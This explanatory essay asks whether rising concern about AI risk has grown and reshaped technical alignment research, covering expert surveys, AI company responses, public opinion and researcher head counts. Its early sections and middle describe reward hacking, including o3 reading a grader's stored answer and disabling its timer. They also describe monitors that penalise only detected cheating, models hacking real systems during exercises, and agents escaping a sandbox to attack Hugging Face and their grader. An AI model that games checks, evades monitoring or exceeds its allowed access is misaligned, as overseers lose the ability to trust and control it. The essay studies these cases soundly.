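# Whether growing attention to AI risk has changed alignment research, and whether more researchers make the problem easier

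## What the question means

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to pursue what the people who build and use them intend. Technical alignment is research on that problem, including cases where a system is more capable than the people overseeing it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the modern concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who give a machine a purpose should be quite sure it is "the purpose which we really desire". The phrase "AI alignment" came into use only around 2016, according to Jha, Svarc and Bagiński in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026).

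For years, only a few dozen people worried about AI risk. The concern has since spread to universities, AI companies, governments and the public, and funding and job applicants have followed. Having far more people working on alignment may be making the problem easier, but "more researchers would help" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often isn't evidence for the others.

### What alignment researchers are trying to fix

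In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. An automatic grader would compare the program's output with a known correct answer and time the program. o3's program searched the grader's running code for the answer the grader had already calculated and returned it without doing the computation itself. It also switched off the mechanism that made the timing accurate, so that it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this case and several like it. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" each time.

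Researchers call this reward hacking. It arises because developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a shortcut earns a high score, training strengthens the shortcut. Ignorance could explain this in older systems, since a program that plays a boat-racing game doesn't understand what a race is for. But o3 could state what the user wanted and still did something else. On another task, METR added instructions not to cheat, which made almost no difference.

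Developers can have a second model watch for cheating and penalise the first whenever it is caught. But METR explains that this training also favours cheating the monitor misses, because only detected cheating is penalised. As models take on harder work, fewer people can tell a brilliant solution from a trick, so the definition of alignment has to cover systems that are more capable than their overseers. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

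Models newer than o3 still cheat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* in 2026 that every model it had checked tried to cheat on its hacking exercises at least some of the time. The security company Gray Swan measured newer models late that year and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The low figure is an improvement, but it is less reassuring than it looks because agents have chances to cheat many times a day, as Gray Swan itself notes in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

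### Alignment, safety and capabilities

AI safety is a wider field than alignment. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes work on misuse, security, evaluation and policy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides the harms into misuse, where a person uses a system to cause harm; misalignment, where the system acts against its developers' intentions; mistakes; and structural risks, which come from many actors and systems interacting. Technical alignment is mostly about misalignment. Solving it would not prevent misuse and might make it worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what it is told will also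 do so for someone with terrible aims.

Alignment is only one part of AI safety, as a case from 2026 shows. Anthropic investigated incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, because a faulty setup had left the exercises connected to the internet. Cutting the connection, a security measure, would have prevented the damage. But the models had also dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, which Anthropic judged to be misalignment. Sealing the test environment and studying why the models carried on are both AI safety work, but only the second is alignment research. Counts of AI safety researchers therefore include people who do not work on alignment.

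Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whatever people use them for. In principle, it is clearly different from alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes mainstream AI researchers, who show what a system can do, from alignment researchers, who must show what nobody can make it do. Where a mainstream researcher would be pleased with a score of 99.9%, an alignment researcher would study the remaining 0.1%.

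The same work often advances both alignment and capabilities. Richard Ngo argues in *Defining alignment research* that the two terms describe AI systems well but research badly. People who say they work on alignment have also advanced capabilities, and they disagree about which of these advances were worthwhile. Paul Christiano has defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, while Eliezer Yudkowsky regards most existing alignment research as useless or actively harmful. A commenter on Ngo's essay proposed counting work as alignment research if the researcher is mainly trying to make AI systems aligned. Ngo replied that a reader could then go through all of someone's papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, without learning whether that person was an alignment researcher.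 His objection is fair, but most head counts probably have to use something like the commenter's rule, because it is easier to find out what people say they are working on than what their work will eventually do.

Researchers also differ in what they mean by an aligned system. Jha and colleagues find three ideals in the literature. An aligned system might be one that reliably does the task it is given, one that does not worsen undesirable trends in society, or one that does not pursue its own goals against human interests and eventually take control. These ideals can conflict. Making a language model invent fewer facts improves its reliability and may also reduce misinformation, but somebody worried about a takeover could object that it makes the model more competent without making its goals any safer. Defining alignment by what developers and users intend covers reliability and the avoidance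 of takeover, and leaves most of the social questions to the broader field of AI safety. Even under this definition, two people can disagree about whether the same result advances alignment.

### Three ways that numbers could matter

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Ten researchers study the fault by reading records of the assistant's work. Each reads 20 records a day, for a total of 200. The company then hires ten more researchers, and the team reads 400 a day. This is a gain in volume, the amount of research produced, because the team spends more hours reading but each hour achieves the same as before.

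Now one of the new people spends a month building a program that picks out the suspicious records and highlights the relevant lines. With it, each researcher can check 200 records a day, so the team of twenty can check 4,000. This increases tractability, which is how much of the problem an added unit of effort solves. The next person to join will check ten times as many records a day as each of the first ten did, with no more talent or effort.

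Through all of this, the assistant has kept deleting tests. It stops when the company acts on what the researchers found, perhaps by changing the training or making the test files read-only. This change to the system could happen with a team of two and no detection program, or fail to happen with a team of two hundred. Research has to be adopted to change anything, but what the company adopts also has to work. If the company used the detection program to penalise the assistant in training, for example, the assistant might stop deleting tests but write subtly wrong code that the program does not flag.

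Alignment research has examples of both kinds of gain beyond volume. An early gain in tractability came from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), it turned a philosophical worry about superintelligence into five technical problems, including reward hacking. A newcomer could work on one of the five without first settling the whole question. A later example is model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in some way so that they can study the misalignment and test remedies, much as biologists use fruit flies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described them to Transformer as "a testing ground for iteration". Benchmarks and shared concepts help in a similar way if they measure the right thing, but a poor benchmark can make many researchers efficient at the wrong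 task.

Changes in the systems depend much more on what developers do than on how many researchers there are. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to its models' training reduced their tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, on a test it had kept out of that training. AISI saw no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a good deal. If so, part of the very wide spread in Gray Swan's rates probably reflects what different companies chose to do.

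Often the missing step is applying existing safety methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. The agents did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the logs in any of these cases, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every one if people had used it. More researchers would not have helped much there unless some of them had worked on getting monitoring adopted.

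### Where the people go

How many people join the field is a separate question from what kinds of work they do. Allocation, the division of people, money and computing power among kinds of work, has three senses that are easy to confuse.

One question is how to divide resources between AI risk and other causes, such as pandemics or malaria. The usual framework for comparing causes uses importance, tractability and neglectedness, and was first created by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The careers charity 80,000 Hours quantified it in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives relative to its importance, though 80,000 Hours counts only the people or dollars and treats importance separately. It defines tractability as the fraction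 of the remaining problem that doubling the current effort would solve. Multiplying the three gives the good done by one more person or dollar.

Suppose 100 people work on a problem and another 100 would solve 1% of it. Each newcomer then contributes 0.01% on average. If the field grows to 1,000 and doubling it would still solve 1%, each newcomer contributes 0.001%. For later arrivals to contribute as much as earlier ones, the work done in between would have to raise the value of a doubling to 10%. Growth makes a problem less neglected, which lowers what the next person adds, but it may also supply tools and concepts that raise it. Whether more researchers make alignment easier depends largely on which effect is bigger. 80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns to be the norm, because people take the best opportunities first, though *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, its plainer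 guide, allows for exceptions when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue.

The framework has known weaknesses. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the definitions used by 80,000 Hours give neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so someone can make a cause look more or less pressing by defining it more narrowly or broadly. This could easily happen with alignment, which looks crowded if we count everyone in AI safety but almost empty if we count only those studying systems more capable than their overseers. Some effort is also indirect. A company that trains its assistant to follow instructions because customers will pay for it is doing some alignment work, even if the company calls it something else.

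In 2023 Rockwell posted the question *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* on an online forum (AIS is AI safety). One commenter, Linch, compared AI safety with preventing biological catastrophes. Suppose the world spends about $1 billion a year on preventing biological catastrophes, and AI safety is ten times as important and tractable, with both factors combined. Then AI safety stops being the more neglected of the two, relative to its importance, when spending on it reaches $10 billion a year. Another commenter, Eli Rose, wanted neglectedness to refer only to the resources going into a problem, not the chance of solving it. This distinction is useful because a problem can receive plenty of resources and still be far from solved.

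Allocation can also mean the split between capabilities and alignment. Bengio and colleagues write that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. Ngo points out that most machine learning research is neither, since it improves performance on a narrow task and is unlikely to generalise far, so ratios of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers need careful interpretation. The ratio still matters alongside the number of alignment researchers, because the field could gain people every year and still fall behind the systems it is meant to make safe.

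Finally, the question can be about how researchers are divided among directions within alignment, which are lines of work with a shared method or goal, such as interpretability. People can move between directions while the field stays the same size. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* (2026), Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said public incidents had narrowed his focus to practical measurements and quick remedies, perhaps at the expense of longer-term scientific understanding. The commenter who wanted to define alignment research by its goals thought it very important for capabilities researchers to switch to alignment, but not particularly important for anyone to move from scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that are hard for them to check) to agent foundations (the mathematical and philosophical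 study of idealized agents).

Public worry about AI leads to safer systems only if it brings in money, the money pays for researchers, the researchers choose directions, and work in those directions produces progress that developers use. Even the first step can fail, because worry doesn't always bring in money. In Rockwell's thread, the researcher Carl Shulman recalled that one might have expected Covid-19 to end the neglect of catastrophic pandemics. But Congress turned down a pandemic prevention bill that Shulman thought pretty good, and engineered pandemics still got little attention. Shulman added that AI safety had always had far more media coverage than people doing something about it.

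## How concern about AI risk spread through universities, companies and the public

Academics, AI companies and the public began to worry about AI at different times, with different effects. Machine-learning researchers' estimates of the danger have hardly changed since 2016, but discussing them has become much more normal. The founders of several leading AI companies were worried about AI from the start and took that as a reason to build it themselves. Public concern jumped in 2023 and attention surged in September 2026, though voters still rank many other issues above AI.

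### Academics

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might be impossible to control once it existed, so its makers would have to get its goals right beforehand. Before the book came out, Bostrom and fellow philosopher Vincent Müller had polled AI experts because opinion seemed so divided, with some people fearing superintelligent machines within a few decades and others ignoring the subject or thinking of it as science fiction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

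In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit less than a year old, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to discuss AI risk with Bostrom and others who took it seriously. The conference produced an open letter calling for research on making AI systems beneficial as well as capable. Thousands of people signed it, and Elon Musk then gave $10 million for such research. The letter did not mention extinction, which probably made it easier for prominent researchers to sign.

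The best record of what ordinary machine-learning researchers think is a survey that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first round and cites Bostrom's book. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading venues. Of about 20,000 people contacted, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and respondents were paid, so that people with no interest in AI risk would have a reason to answer.

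Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Version of the question | 2022: median (mean) | 2023: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

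The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

The second row should not be higher than the first, because extinction through losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances and so cannot be more likely. But in both years people asked about control gave higher figures, presumably because the wording brought a particular disaster to mind. Wording had a far bigger effect on forecasts of timing. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. They also cite an experiment by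 Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events.

The survey is better evidence of how common worry about AI is than of how dangerous AI is, so its 5% figure should not be treated as a measurement of the danger. AI Impacts seems right in its modest claim that some people who worked in AI were worried about extinction, contrary to a common assumption.

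Between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner without becoming more afraid of it. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was the same in both years. The fourteen months before the 2023 survey included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk. Over that period, the forecast date for machines that could do every task moved 13 years closer, after moving only one year closer in the previous six years. The extinction figures did not change, and on a more general question the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The surveys did not cover all the same people, since the median respondent in 2023 had spent only five years in their area of AI. Newcomers may therefore have brought roughly the same fears as the researchers who were there before them.

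Critics have suspected that worried people were more likely to answer. AI Impacts reports that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. People who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. Answers were much higher among people who chose to attend an event on AI existential risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer to an adapted version of the question, before the event began, was between 40% and 60%.

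Experts who are more familiar with the arguments about AI risk seem to be more concerned about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned about catastrophe. Similarly, Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates of the risk. Learning about AI safety may make researchers more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

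Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. In May and June 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Two experts who agree about the danger of a given system can still give very different odds because they expect different systems.

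Researchers who are concerned about AI risk may not change what they work on. In 2023, 70% of researchers surveyed thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, a larger share than in 2016 but hardly larger than in 2022. When Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than those other problems.

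After a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments gave the subject official scientific standing by commissioning the *International AI Safety Report* from a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The reports cover many risks besides extinction. The first full report found that experts' views on loss of control ranged from implausible to likely, as the surveys would suggest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) says that the question of extinction has moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and suspects that their answers echo published polls of experts.

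### Companies

Three of the leading AI companies grew out of worry about AI as well as enthusiasm for it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. The following year Legg told an interviewer that AI was the biggest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, eleven months after the Puerto Rico conference, with Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. It said it aimed to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make money from it.

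Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains the reasoning behind the company, which was that if Anthropic built AI carefully and published its safety methods, other companies could copy them, and those that refused would lose good people. Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Concern among researchers could plausibly change what companies do in this way, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he benefits if it is true. He also concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

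Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product. According to Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, the company intends to advance AI's capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Concern about AI has therefore drawn people and investment into capabilities research as well as alignment. Growing concern does not necessarily shift the balance towards alignment, even when everyone involved is sincere.

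Company leaders' public statements have also varied in how much they required of signatories. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major company did so. Musk signed the letter and in July announced a new AI company, xAI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the statement, which did not require them to do anything.

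Then interest faded. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei says that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that a backlash was inevitable because some of the least sensible voices demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Worry has since risen above its 2023–2024 level.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment, connected to the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt. The same month, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help them "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους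 τους ανθρώπους»* reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that society might need more time, but that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

The heads of the companies followed on Saturday, September 12. Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. New York time, and Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The four men signed nothing together, though people have called this an agreement. Musk's endorsement was three words long, and Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Berkowitz left open whether they even meant the same thing by "slow". In an interview that came out the same day, Altman hinted at a more formal, coordinated safety plan, which would require the companies to put aside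 their egos and rivalry (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would negotiate with authoritarian states, above all China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps need cooperation from governments. Amodei would slow down only as far as American companies' lead over China allows.

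Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face agents would have been catastrophic if they had been more capable and no better aligned. Amodei also defends having opposed a slowdown in 2023, arguing that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei argues that current models offer endless material, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If this is right, changes in the models have made alignment more tractable, because the same number of researchers can learn more now than in 2023. But much of the benefit of slowing down would depend on having researchers ready to use the time.

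Other explanations were less flattering. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know they were trying to write the rules in their own favour. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. The companies may well have had these motives, but they fit less easily with the account of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi. He says that current employees rarely speak publicly about existential risk because their employers discourage it, mostly through cultural pressure. A company using fear as marketing would have no reason to do that. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which is a costly thing to say if the concern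 isn't sincere.

By November some of this had happened. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was proposing legislation to require audits and speed limits for AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI had published figures showing how quickly its models were getting better at predicting text during their initial training. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI also asked other companies to publish theirs and suggested using the measure to pace development. None of this has slowed development yet, but letting outside evaluators work inside a company is a bigger concession than signing a one-sentence statement about extinction.

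### The public and lawmakers

The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and was still about that high in 2025, at 50%. Because the question is about ordinary uses of AI, someone who dislikes automated customer service can give the same answer as someone who fears extinction.

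Two efforts in 2025 were explicitly about extinction. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent machine the goals its makers want, and that one built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In October the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon.

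The largest burst of public attention came from Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic doing capabilities research on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In posts quoted at length in Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted their fear in private. Coxon thought most of OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them and felt trapped in a race.

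About 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The posts may have become more credible when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%.

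Soon afterwards the Democratic pollster David Shor released new figures, which thezvi reproduced. Among voters, 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% thought it would probably cause widespread job losses within ten years. Large majorities in both parties wanted the government to act immediately, even after hearing about the risk from China. Shor also found that the importance voters attach to AI had risen as much in a single week as in the whole previous year. That year would have included the Hugging Face incident, so voters seem to have been affected more by a week of hearing insiders say they were frightened than by agents breaking into a real company.

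But when somebody asked Shor after the surge where AI stood among the issues voters cared about, the answer was 22nd out of 39, about level with crime. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. It is easy to agree that AI could threaten humanity, especially when a person need only think it somewhat likely that AI *could* pose a threat. In a ranking, people have to choose between AI and the price of food. Politicians mostly respond to the ranking because it shows which issues might change someone's vote.

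The public also looks calmer when asked for the odds of a specific event. In the 2026 expert panel, Forecasting Research asked how likely it was that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting events) and 35% among the public. This would be hard to guess from the 64% in Shor's poll. Public concern about AI appears to be broad but not very deep, and which of these a poll shows can depend on the wording of its questions.

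Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September, he arranged to meet one member of Congress in Washington, and about six came, asking how much time was left and what they should do. Representative Greg Casar had already begun to take the risk of extinction seriously after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. With 51 days left before the midterm elections, legislators begged the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

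A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents took evidence from the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that test AI models. An observer whom Mowshowitz quotes found the senators well informed. By this account, they knew the details of the Hugging Face incident, wanted new laws and stricter liability, and could explain for themselves why AI systems that build their successors might become harder to understand with each generation. One asked whether to make the practice illegal. The observer was delighted with the hearing, which may have coloured the account, and the few senators who took an interest may not be typical of Congress. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI, and California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena.

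### Attention and action

In a 2023 comment in Rockwell's thread, Carl Shulman said that AI safety had always had more media coverage than people working on it, and that this might continue. The comment also gives a test of whether this has changed. Attention would have to produce more than a few hundred people working on the problem itself, without being diverted to something else, and governments would have to put safety first when it conflicted with other goals, such as winning a race. Pandemic prevention had failed a similar test after Covid-19.

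The record since 2023 mostly supports Shulman on the second condition. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and in August it set up a voluntary security review for advanced models before release. The White House later produced an accord recommending steps similar to Amodei's, and the United States and China established a hotline for reporting incidents. These are real measures, but none required the government to give up much that it wanted. Amodei's plan did require that, and President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Xi Jinping called the proposal a Cold War playbook. Senators were still calling for action in late November.

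The comparison with Covid-19 is imperfect because preventing a pandemic depends on many governments, hospitals and laboratories, whereas a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. The heads of these companies can change what they do without waiting for Congress, as Altman said of safety measures in September. The companies responded within days to an outcry over incidents that had done little damage, while pandemic policy did not change that quickly even after a disease had killed millions. Competition still limits how far the companies will go. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists rivalry at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles to any coordinated slowdown.

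Vasco Grilo objected in the same thread that Shulman's measure leaves out the rest of the world. Even if Covid-19 sent few people to work on the worst pandemics, it may have increased the number working on pandemics in general, and some of that work would help. Shulman replied that people who focus on the most extreme risks do whole kinds of work that nobody else attempts. Both points apply to AI. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in autumn 2026 to avoid helping to make faster AI chips, and other employees began organising across companies to hold their bosses to the promises of September 12. If these efforts slow capabilities research, they give alignment researchers more time, although they produce no alignment research themselves and would not show up in a count of alignment researchers.

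Jobs also take longer to appear than headlines. A person who read Coxon's posts in September could not have become a productive alignment researcher by December, so a gap in the first few months proves little. Still, the openings that followed were few compared with the size of the audience. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the opportunities to get involved on September 12 and in the following days were better than ever. One of the blog's examples was a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute under Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, who hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have between 30 and 100 by September 2027.

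## How many people work on technical alignment

By the best-known count, technical AI safety had the equivalent of 604 full-time researchers in September 2025. If Tsimerman's institute hires 30 mathematicians, that number will grow by about 5%. Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so every estimate depends on whom it includes. Reasonable choices give totals from a few hundred to a few thousand, and they also affect the estimated growth rate.

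### Counting organisation by organisation

Stephen McAleese first estimated the size of the field in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). He listed organisations doing technical work meant to reduce existential risk from AI, then estimated the number of staff at each from web pages, publications, LinkedIn and questions to employees. He counted full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one. He added 80 people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, but worked at none of the listed organisations, many of them independent researchers or students. The total was 277, with a range of 99 to 558, which he rounded to 300. Other estimates of the number of technical researchers from about that time were between 100 and 200.

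In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese repeated the estimate with 67 active organisations and reached 604 FTEs. The first version had 620, before a reader spotted a duplicate entry. He fitted an exponential curve to the years since 2010 and got growth of 21% a year. At that rate, the field doubles about every 3.6 years and would pass 1,000 FTEs in 2028. The 2022 model had predicted 484 for 2025, about 20% too low.

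The two lists don't cover the same people, though the field seems to have doubled in three years and grown more than forecast. Comparing the lists row by row shows that the increase is made up of quite different parts.

| Difference between the two lists | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Total in 2022 | 277 |
| Net change at the 21 groups named in 2022 | +26 |
| Other groups founded in 2023 or later | +238 |
| Older groups missing from the 2022 list | +143 |
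| Independent researchers and students, no longer counted as a group | −80 |
| Total in 2025 | 604 |

Many of the 143 people at older groups were probably doing similar work in 2022, before McAleese listed them. If all of them were, and there are still 80 independent researchers and students, the field grew from 420 to 684, about 18% a year. If those groups were smaller in 2022, it grew faster. Either way, most of the new jobs were at new organisations, the largest being the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs. The groups McAleese named in 2022 hardly grew in total, because three closed or stopped doing research and his estimates for several others fell.

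The fitted growth rate was 28% a year in 2022 and 21% in 2025, but the drop is not good evidence of a slowdown because McAleese changed the model. The first model assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its current size. The second assumed that each was founded at its current size, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early years and flattens the curve. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing this research in 2015, while the model had about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high. Growth since 2010 was therefore probably faster than 21% a year, even if growth since 2022 was not.

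### People the lists leave out

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations, which left out many academics who work on safety without using the name. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who spends part of the week on benchmarks and the rest on new alignment methods but is not counted in the total. The critic also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical list has only one, at Peking University. Finally, the critic put the Center's technical staff at 18, whereas McAleese had 10.

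Another reader estimated the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022 McAleese put the number of people working on technical safety in 2016 at fewer than 50, but by 2025 his figure for the same year was above 100. If each new count adds people who had already been working in the field for years, today's count may be too low by 50% to 100%, and the real number would be between about 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but that part of the revision came from the change of model. This means the undercount is probably smaller than the reader calculated.

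Other errors make the figure of 604 FTEs too high as a measure of alignment work in particular. About 100 of those FTEs are at organisations that mainly do evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities as well as misalignment, and another 21 are at AI security organisations. McAleese also found about 500 FTEs in non-technical work such as policy and governance, so the often-quoted total of 1,100 is nearly twice the technical figure.

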